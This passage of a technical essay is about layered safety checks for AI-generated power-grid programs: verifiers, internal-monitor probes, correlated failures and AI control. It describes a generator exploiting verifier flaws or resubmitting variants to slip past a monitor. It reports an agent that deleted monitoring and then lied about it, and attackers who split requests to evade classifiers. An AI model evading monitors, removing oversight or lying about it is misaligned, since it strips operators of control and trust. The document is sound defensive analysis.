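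ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which gives a best estimate based on the assumption that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. In the example with 100 parts, the estimated typical effect would be 1 point, which implies that the right answer nearly always wins. For the network that picks the largest number, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

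Unlike a proof, such an estimate can turn out to be wrong when someone discovers a new connection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these gives 10⁻¹⁸. About three million random tests are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Training a generator against a verifier could create such a connection, so the estimate's reliability depends on how thorough the search for structure was.

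### Surprise accounting

ARC needed a way to judge whether a heuristic explanation is any good. Hilton's essay proposes *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how surprising a network's behaviour remains once someone has explained it:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left over

One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. An explanation adds to the first term whenever it relies on a detail of the network that could easily have been different, so researchers can't explain everything with a long list of special cases.

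Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. Its two halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
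| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each "true" is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. An OR gate gives "true" for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which lowers the surprise of each answer to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and, on its own, removes only slightly more than that in surprise. Combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that one half always gives the opposite answer to the other, so one of them must be true and no surprise is left.

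Hilton had made the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to get the other, so there was probably nothing more to find. More generally, ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into producing it. In this example the final explanation is also a proof, but a good explanation doesn't have to be one.

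### What has worked on larger networks

By this standard, researchers still fully understand only tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC explained one with 10 parameters in about 40 bits, and predicted its error rate of roughly one in 13,000. It more or less understands one with 32 parameters. In a network with 432 parameters, researchers worked out approximately what five of the 16 neurons do, but they couldn't use this to estimate accuracy as well as random testing does.

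Researchers can handle much larger networks if the weights are random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied untrained networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs, calculates averages, variances and more complex statistics for the first layer, and uses those to estimate the same statistics for the next. It never runs an input through the network. For the same amount of computing, the best versions beat random sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

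The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. When it used as much computation as about 5,700 random samples, its typical error on networks with four hidden layers was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. That many random samples would usually include no such event. This matters for safety because a rare failure may become common after deployment. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

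These estimates are harder to make for trained networks, because training creates the kind of structure they assume is absent. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that in small trained transformers, methods that extrapolate from activations beat simple random sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. But they did worse than importance sampling, which tries inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output.

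Mike Winer of ARC writes that the organization doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a trained network and using it in an estimate. Examining the finished weights may not be enough to find that structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could in principle be scrambled the same way. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it, but a grid operator who bought a finished generator wouldn't have that record.

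In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, points out that nobody can analyse GPT-5.6's mechanism to predict how often it will solve simple mathematics problems. He is fairly confident that good explanations exist, but thinks the chance that finding them is practical is less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

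### Universal claims about circuits

Other researchers still require proof, but only for a limited range of inputs. Interpretability researchers often attribute a behaviour to a small part of the network, called a *circuit*. They usually test this by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and checking, on a sample of inputs, that the output hardly changes.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that a circuit agrees with the full network, within a set tolerance, on every input in a continuous region. They placed the circuit and the network side by side, gave both the same input, and used an existing verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The regions were small neighbourhoods around images, and the networks were small image models of the kind used in verification competitions.

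Circuits chosen by sampling kept their agreement throughout the region in 9.5 to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proved circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger. But on one image dataset, finding a proved circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling.

These results are a good argument for requiring universal claims. If a circuit fails on inputs almost identical to the tested ones, engineers can't safely use it to predict the network's behaviour or repair the network. A universal claim also rules out other routes through the network that produce the same behaviour, at least within the stated region, and a failed proof may supply an input that reveals such a route. Software engineers similarly prove that one routine never misuses memory without claiming that the whole browser will never crash.

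The objection is that such claims don't extend to frontier models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art networks. Even with a much faster verifier, someone would have to define the range of inputs, and small changes to an image are far easier to define than all the requests a grid operator might make. The objection seems right about the generator for now, but it is much weaker for small networks with a narrow job.

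### What a gatekeeper could use now

Since nobody can prove much about a large generator, the operator still has to check each program. But the gatekeeper may contain small networks, such as one that labels buildings as hospitals or offices. An existing verifier might prove that a building's label stays the same when the building's electricity readings vary within set limits. Engineers might not need to understand the network for that, but a proved circuit could help them discover what the label depends on. If it depends mostly on electricity use at night, they would know to check small clinics that close in the evening. The stability proof alone wouldn't reveal errors on these clinics, because the network could consistently label them as offices.

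Engineers can also use a bound to test a claim that someone understands a network. If a supplier says it knows how a small learned controller works, the engineers can ask it to use that explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the controller. If the proven minimum is near zero, the controller could still be safe, but the engineers would have no reason to rely on the explanation.

Heuristic estimates are not yet a sound basis for approving anything, because one missed connection can make a disaster look far rarer than it is. At most, an operator could use them to choose where to test. If an estimate suggested that the controller might send an extreme command once in 100,000 steps, engineers could search for inputs that trigger it. Any they found would be useful even if the estimate was wrong.

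## How the errors of two checks combine

As long as the operator has to check every program, the number of harmful programs that reach the grid depends on how often the verifier and the internal monitor miss the same one. That rate can't be calculated from their separate accuracy figures alone.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose a generator submits 10,000 programs, 100 of them harmful. The verifier rejects 95 of the harmful programs and passes the other 5, along with all 9,900 harmless ones. The monitor flags 90% of harmful programs in general and 1% of harmless ones. The operator installs a program only if the verifier passes it and the monitor doesn't flag it.

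The *joint miss rate* is the probability that a harmful output gets past both checks:

P(both miss | harmful) = P(verifier misses | harmful) × P(monitor misses | harmful, verifier missed)

The first factor is 5%. The second is the monitor's miss rate on harmful programs that the verifier missed, which may be very different from its usual 10%. If it is also 10%, the checks are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among harmful programs, a miss by the verifier makes a miss by the monitor neither more nor less likely. The joint miss rate is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 5 harmful programs in 1,000. If the monitor instead misses 60% of the harmful programs that the verifier missed, the joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 30 in 1,000.

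| | Conditionally independent | Monitor catches 40% of the verifier's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful programs the verifier passes | 5 | 5 |
| Of these, the monitor catches | 4.5 | 2 |
| Harmful programs installed | 0.5 | 3 |
| Harmless programs flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Inspections per harmful program stopped | 23 | about 50 |

The monitor's overall catch rate is 90% in both columns. In the right-hand column, it misses 3 of the 5 programs that got past the verifier and 7 of the other 95.

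Independence between the two checks matters only among the harmful programs. Across all 10,000 programs, their verdicts should be strongly correlated, because both checks are supposed to detect harm.

### Outputs that are hard for both checks

Two checks can fail together even if neither influences the other. Suppose 90 of the harmful programs are obvious and 10 are subtle. The verifier rejects all the obvious ones and passes 5 of the subtle ones. The monitor misses 4 of the obvious ones and 6 of the subtle ones. Every harmful program that passes the verifier is therefore subtle, and the monitor misses 60% of subtle programs. Even if the checks are independent within each group, 5 × 0.6 = 3 harmful programs get through both, as in the right-hand column.

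Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two ordinary checks, A and B:

joint miss rate = *m*_A × *m*_B + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

Here *m* is a check's average miss rate and *θ* is its chance of missing a particular harmful output. The covariance is positive when the same outputs tend to be hard for both checks. In the example it is 0.025, five times the product of the two miss rates. It would be negative if the monitor were weak on obvious programs and perfect on subtle ones, and then no harmful program would get past both checks. An operator can therefore get a lower combined miss rate than independent checks would give by choosing a monitor that is good at catching the outputs the verifier tends to miss.

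### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known evidence on this question comes from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the computer uses the answer that the majority of versions give. The method's reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

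Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

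Six versions never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults appeared in at least two programs, and these shared faults involved both universities.

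The failure counts also show that overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to choosing a second check. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 tests. Version 12, from Irvine, failed on only 427, but these included all 71, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 7. Version 22, also from Irvine, had the most failures of any version, 9,656, but none coincided with version 7's. Anyone choosing a backup for version 7 by reliability would have preferred version 12 to version 22.

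The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation implies, not that they are worthless. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), their result is relevant again because language models have made extra versions cheap and people have started experimenting with them. Several programs from one language model probably share more mistakes than the students' programs did, because the students had different educations.

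### How a verifier and a monitor come to share errors

A gatekeeper and an internal monitor use different evidence, so they are more likely to fail separately than two versions of one program are, though developers can easily lose this advantage.

One way the two checks can fail together is through *common training data*. If a generator and a learned simulator trained on the same records, both may be wrong about deep dips in frequency. The monitor then has nothing to detect in the same cases where the verifier fails.

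Using the same model as generator and verifier has a similar effect. Suppose a language model wrongly treats a type of battery as safe to discharge completely, and writes a program that discharges it completely. A copy of the model that judges the program or drafts its specification makes the same mistake, so the program passes. A probe for deception won't flag the program either, because the generator isn't hiding anything.

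*Labels from the verifier* are the worst case. If engineers train a probe on past programs and label everything the verifier passed as good, the probe learns to pass the programs the verifier wrongly accepted. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would catch 95 of the 100 harmful programs in the example, a higher rate than the original monitor's 90%, but it would catch none of the 5 that the verifier misses.

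In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment methods tend to fail together. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in 10 if they always failed together. They checked seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods, which train a model on feedback from people or other AI systems, shared nearly all their weaknesses.

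By contrast, *representation engineering*, which finds and edits concepts in a model's activations, was weakest against models that learn to deceive early in training and models that generalize badly from alignment training. Dung and Mai judged that neither problem would defeat *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals and could act as a guardrail for other AI. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the closest pair in their list to interpretability plus a gatekeeper, so the result is mildly encouraging. But they based these judgements on argument rather than measurements of how often the methods fail together, and they call the analysis exploratory.

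### When one check may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without knowing the covariance. Their work grew out of the protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either a primary or a secondary system could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

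In the hybrid design, a *demand* is a harmful output, and either check can block it. Let *p*_A be the probability that the internal monitor misses a harmful output, and *p*_B the probability that the proof checker is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one harmful output it would accept. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A harmful output gets through only if the monitor misses it and the checker is imperfect, because a perfect checker never accepts one.
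2. Assume the worst about an imperfect checker, that it accepts every harmful output the monitor misses.
3. Whether the checker has a flaw is a fact about the checker as a whole and is the same for every output. For an output drawn at random, the flaw's existence therefore doesn't change the chance that the monitor misses it.
4. The two probabilities can be multiplied, so the joint miss rate is at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

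Step 3 doesn't work for two ordinary checks. If one misses an output, that output is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to miss it too.

With *p*_A = 0.1 and *p*_B = 0.001, at most one harmful output in 10,000 gets through on average. There is a 99.9% chance that the checker has no flaw and nothing gets through. In the other 0.1% of cases, all the harmful outputs the monitor misses, 10 of the 100, might get through.

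A real assessment also has to allow for causes that defeat both checks at once, such as a requirement that everyone misunderstood. Littlewood and Rushby give these a probability *C* of their own:

probability of failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessors' estimates in the absence of such a cause. With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *P*_A = 10⁻³ and *P*_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making the second channel ten times more trustworthy lowers it only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because *C* now dominates. British nuclear assessors work with a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common causes and don't accept claims of anything lower.

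### What breaks when a generator chooses the outputs

A small proof checker looks ideal for the possibly perfect channel. People can read its few hundred lines. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 is credible for simple, formally verified software. The error in Lean's kernel shows that the probability isn't zero, but it may well be low.

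However, "perfect" here means that the channel never allows a critical failure in reality. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a valid proof of correctness doesn't guarantee this, because the specification may be flawed. For the grid, *p*_B must therefore include the chance of any gap in the specification or the simulation that would let a harmful program through. Engineers might reasonably put that at 80% or more. At 80%, the bound is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, hardly better than the monitor's 0.1 alone. The gatekeeper may still reject most harmful programs, but under the argument from perfection, that hardly lowers the bound.

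A monitor can cause danger while working as specified, as one did on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The aircraft had stalled, and the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while.

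The other difficulty is step 3, which requires outputs to arrive independently of the checker's flaws. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must estimate *p*_A from tests selected with the same probabilities as in real operation. Unlike a nuclear reactor, which doesn't search for faults in its protection system, a generator under optimization may find a flaw in the checker and submit programs that exploit it. These programs may be very different from the harmful ones that engineers used to test the monitor.

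If *p*_B is 0.001 but the monitor misses 60% of the programs that exploit a flaw in the checker, the bound rises from one in 10,000 to six in 10,000. The generator may also submit many more harmful programs once exploiting the flaw earns a reward. If developers have also trained the generator against the monitor, the monitor might miss nearly all of them. The only bound that holds however the generator chooses its outputs is *p*_B, which doesn't depend on the monitor. To claim a tighter bound, the operator has to measure the monitor's miss rate on outputs from a generator that has been searching for loopholes.

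### Blocking, agreeing or adding up the evidence

So far the operator has blocked a program if either check rejected it. To compare this with other rules, suppose that the verifier also rejects 2% of harmless programs because its model of the grid is conservative, and that the two checks' false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Harmful programs installed if the checks are conditionally independent | Harmful programs installed if the monitor catches 40% of the verifier's misses | Harmless programs blocked |
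|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 5 | 5 | 198 |
| Block if either objects | 0.5 | 3 | 295 |
| Block only if both object | 14.5 | 12 | 2 |

Blocking a program only when both checks object almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets through more harmful programs than the verifier would alone. The operator also ends up installing some programs that failed verification, and so loses the guarantee the gatekeeper was meant to provide.

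An Airbus A340 had a fuel warning that worked in a similar way. In 2005, on a flight from Hong Kong to London, two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably to avoid false alarms. Investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger the warning.

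Most checks produce more than a yes or no. A verifier might report how close the frequency came to its limit, and a probe reports a score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the best way to use such evidence. For any tolerable rate of false alarms, the operator catches the most harmful programs by blocking those with the highest *likelihood ratio*:

*Λ* = P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | harmless)

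If the two checks are independent among harmful programs and also among harmless ones, *Λ* is the product of their separate ratios. Suppose a narrow frequency margin is three times as common among harmful programs as among harmless ones, and a moderately high probe score is four times as common. A program with both then has a ratio of 12. An operator who blocks programs at a ratio of 10 would block it, although neither reading alone reaches that threshold.

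If the probe score is high because the program runs the frequency low, the two readings are partly the same evidence, and multiplying them counts it twice. Simple verdicts can be double-counted in the same way. With the figures in the table, "verifier passes, monitor objects" has a ratio of 4.6 if the checks are independent and 2.0 if they aren't. Since only 1% of programs are harmful, the chance that such a program is harmful is about 4% if the checks are independent and 2% if they aren't. Jiang and colleagues gave the detectors equal weights in their combined score, which avoids having to estimate the dependence but can let a weak detector dilute a strong one.

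The lemma also assumes that the two probability distributions are known and stay the same. For a fault nobody has discovered, there are no harmful examples from which to estimate the ratio's numerator. A generator that adapts to the rule will also change that numerator.

Adding up evidence also lets a very reassuring score from one check cancel an objection from the other, so such a generator can concentrate on whichever check is easier to influence. If either check can block a program, the generator has to get past both. The grid operator should therefore probably treat a failed proof as final, and use the combined evidence to decide which accepted programs engineers inspect first.

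### Guards in safety engineering

Engineers who build railways and aircraft controls expect to understand almost completely how a critical system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. In the *dependability* view, engineers should therefore trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that they do understand.

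Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, observe that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as systems contain more AI. They think it should shift the other way. A gatekeeper fits their approach well, but an internal monitor fits less well because it is usually a learned component itself and its evidence comes from the network that engineers were trying not to trust. The monitor could still be an extra layer, as long as the case for safety doesn't depend on it.

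This seems right for simple hazards. A guard that disconnects a battery when the frequency leaves its limits needs only a meter and a switch. But a guard that keeps hospitals connected may need a neural network to recognize them, so engineers would again rely on learned components. The guard and the generator may also have learned to recognize hospitals from the same data. Engineers could then use interpretability to check whether both depend on the same cues.

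*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), another paper by Bloomfield and Rushby, begins its analysis by defining the system. For the grid, the system includes the generator and its two checks, the circuit breakers, any backup controller and the control-room staff. A harmful program that gets past both checks may still do little damage if a breaker trips in time. The operator should consider the whole system when working out how low the joint miss rate needs to be, and may find that a better breaker reduces the risk more cheaply than a better probe.

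### Measuring the overlap

Engineers can test for conditional independence by comparing the monitor's catch rate on harmful outputs that the verifier rejected with its catch rate on those the verifier passed. In the example with three harmful programs installed, these rates are 93% and 40%. The hard part is finding enough harmful outputs that the verifier passed.

Engineers could plant a fault by removing a known effect, such as the disconnection of solar panels, from a copy of the simulation. They would let a generator optimize its programs against that copy, then use the full simulation to identify the harmful programs that the copy accepted. They could also restore faults they have already fixed in the verifier. Both methods can supply plenty of cases, but undiscovered faults may be harder to detect than these.

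Auditing a random sample of accepted programs gives more realistic cases, but very few. With 5 harmful programs among 9,905 accepted, engineers would have to audit about 2,000 to find one. The sample must also include programs the monitor didn't flag. If engineers audit only flagged programs, every false acceptance they find will be one the monitor caught, so its catch rate will appear to be 100%.

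A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the monitor's catch rate. If the monitor catches 4 of 5 known false acceptances, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 28% to over 99%. If it catches 45 of 50, the interval is 78% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99%, engineers would need about 300 cases with no misses. These figures assume that the cases are independent. Fifty programs that exploit the same missing solar panels are closer to one case than to 50, so engineers should count distinct faults.

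Measurement becomes impractical when the required reliability is extremely high. At NASA, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the level life-critical systems require. But a grid operator can realistically find out whether a monitor catches closer to 40% or 90% of the known kinds of mistake the verifier makes. That would be enough to decide whether the monitor is worth its false alarms, though the operator would have to repeat the test whenever further training changed the generator.

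## Monitoring outputs that have passed verification

Some harmful programs will get past both the verifier and the internal monitor, so the grid operator has to keep checking a program after installing it. *AI control* means limiting the harm an AI can do even if it works against the people overseeing it. Most measures used after approval also protect against unintentional mistakes, so the operator can use them without knowing what the generator is trying to do.

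### Why approval isn't enough

A simulation that was accurate when it was approved can become wrong later. Suppose it allows for the loss of 2 gigawatts of rooftop solar, the country's total at the time. If households add 3% a month, the total will be about 2.85 gigawatts a year later. The proof will still be valid for the simulated grid, but it won't cover the loss of all the panels on the real one.

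A series of programs can also cause harm even when each one is acceptable on its own. Suppose the operator installs a new program every day, and each one lowers the batteries' charge by 3% of their capacity. Frequency and line loads stay within bounds, so the verifier passes every program. After 20 days, batteries that started full are at 40%, which is too low when a storm comes and half their capacity is needed. Every approval was correct under the specification, which covered one day at a time. A limit on how far the charge may fall over a month would close this gap, but someone has to anticipate the problem to include that limit.

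Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that all meet their requirements. Engineers tend to miss these interactions when they define the system too narrowly.

### Five layers for a grid program

Verification comes first, before the program has affected anything. It is the only layer that covers every case in the world model, including rare ones that might not occur for years.

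The operator then *reads the generator's internals*. If the generator represents a difference between the simulation and the real grid, this layer can reveal the difference before it shows up in the grid's behavior. The later layers can react only to what the program does.

Next the operator runs the program with limited permissions. It might control one region at first, and separate hardware might refuse any command that changes a battery's output too fast. These limits hold even if the simulation is wrong. If the verifier proved that the program never sends such a command, a refusal means that either the running program isn't the one the verifier checked, or it is receiving information that the model didn't cover.

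The program also shouldn't be able to change its own monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that an OpenAI agent deleted the monitoring from a user's code because a reference example didn't include any, then denied doing it. Days before OpenAI disclosed this, three US agencies recommended routing any network access agents need through a monitored gateway.

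While the program runs, the operator *compares observations with the world model's predictions*. Ammann includes this in ARIA's plans as an extra defence that would bring unexpected readings to people's attention. A simple version looks at each reading separately, but it misses small errors that persist. A standard method from quality control, the cumulative sum, adds them up. Let *z* be the predicted frequency minus the measured one, divided by the simulation's usual error. The running total *T* starts at zero, and each new reading changes it to

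max(0, *T* + *z* − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when *T* passes 15. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. Suppose there is one reading a second, the usual error is 0.01 hertz, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the simulation is right, false alarms occur about once every eight months. If the grid runs 0.01 hertz lower than predicted, the alarm goes off after about 30 seconds, although no single reading looks unusual. If it runs 0.05 hertz lower, the alarm goes off after about four seconds. Real errors tend to persist from one second to the next, so the operator would have to set the threshold using records from the grid.

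Monitoring is the only layer that tests the simulation against the states the new program actually produces. But it won't reveal the missing solar panels until the first deep dip, and it can't detect a flaw in the specification. If a program holds the frequency steady by cutting off a small town, and the simulation predicts this, monitoring will find no discrepancy.

The last layer is a *switch to a backup controller*. The operator can use it without knowing what went wrong, but has to use it early enough. Suppose the backup takes 10 seconds to gain control and the frequency can fall by at most 0.02 hertz per second in that time. The operator must then switch at 49.7 hertz or above to keep the frequency from falling below 49.5. The figure of 0.02 also comes from a model, so the operator should choose a pessimistic figure. The backup should also hold enough reserve to cope without the solar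 panels. A backup tuned on the same faulty simulation might fail in the same dip.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures, such as a faulty train that comes to a halt, from unsafe ones. A national grid can't halt, so its safe failure is to run on the backup at a higher cost. Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative. That view seems too dismissive of proofs about well-understood equipment, but the later layers would be worth having even if the proof were weaker than the operator believed.

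### When the verifier and the internal monitor disagree

| Verifier | Internal monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | No alarm | Install with limited permissions and audit a random sample |
| Passes | Alarm | Delay, keep the old program running and investigate |
| Rejects | No alarm | Reject, then check whether the monitor missed something or the model is too cautious |
| Rejects | Alarm | Reject and re-examine earlier programs from the same generator |

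The hybrid design is meant for the case in the second row. Delay usually does little harm on a grid, because the old program still works. Engineers can use the time to look for a fault in the simulation. If they find one, they should correct it and verify every installed program again, since earlier ones may depend on the same fault.

Reviewers will often find nothing wrong with a program the monitor has flagged. The operator then has to choose between rejecting the program and trying it where mistakes are reversible, such as in one region with a backup ready. Setting a deadline and a default decision in advance helps, because otherwise good programs may wait indefinitely, or tired reviewers may start approving whatever the monitor flags. If a program's mistakes would be irreversible, the default should be to reject it.

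The operator shouldn't let the generator resubmit small variations of a flagged program until one avoids the alarm. If each variation of a harmful program has a 20% chance of avoiding the alarm, and the chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 10 will avoid it. An operator who allowed this would in effect be optimizing against the monitor, with the same risks as training on it. A revised program should go back to the engineers who investigated the first one.

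In the third row, the lack of an alarm from the monitor is not a reason to overrule the verifier. If many rejected programs turn out to be harmless, engineers can narrow the range of cases the simulation allows, but only if evidence about the grid justifies the narrower range.

### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes alongside separate classifiers to stop people from misusing their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

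Their main difficulty was the length of requests to Gemini, which can run to a million tokens, far too many for a plain average of the token scores to work. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest. They trained it only on short requests, because training on long ones took 22 times the computing resources. The table compares it with a plain averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to judge the same requests.

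| | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary, very long requests | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 7% | 11% | 14% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Missed attacks, very long requests | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 26% | 63% | 14% |
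| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories by an AI | 42% | 48% | 21% |

The selected probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that Flash does, since Gemini has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues therefore run the probe on every request and use Flash only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the higher one. Sending Flash about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty is large. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute.

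Both the probe and Flash missed more attacks when the attacks developed over several turns. The grid's batteries pose a similar problem, because no single step looks harmful. Average accuracy can be misleading, because deliberately disguised requests (last row) are much harder to detect than ordinary attacks.

Anthropic uses classifiers to protect Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked requests and answers separately, and attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the answer together with the request. People trying to break the new system found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but it cost about 50% more to run.

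They then reduced the computing needed by using two stages. A linear probe screens every exchange while Claude is writing. When it raises an alarm, the system passes the exchange to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier, instead of refusing the request. A false alarm in the first stage therefore only uses some extra computing, so the first stage can be very sensitive. The final system needs about a fortieth as much computing as the single classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

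Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier picked up partly different signals and were more robust together than either was alone, which is encouraging for hybrid designs. But in both companies' systems, the check that uses more compute doesn't run if the probe's score is low. A gatekeeper design shouldn't include this feature, because a low probe score could then exempt a program from verification.

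Both systems show that probes are feasible and affordable at scale, but they target misuse by users, so they don't show whether probes would catch a generator that exploits its verifier. Google's probes run only on the request, before Gemini has written anything. Both companies could also get examples of misuse from experts, whereas an operator looking for an undiscovered fault can't get examples of it.

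### Outside reviews of developers' monitoring

Developers also monitor their own models for signs of working against them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

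In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

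If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, the argument that it is low will weaken as the models improve. Internal monitoring would have to become much more reliable to replace limited capabilities as the main reason for confidence.

Monitoring can also fail simply because some outputs are never checked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic came across that set a month later while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious. A better detector wouldn't have caught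 the fourth case earlier, because nobody had run one on those transcripts. An operator should therefore check that the probe runs on every copy of the generator, including any that only help with drafts.

### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

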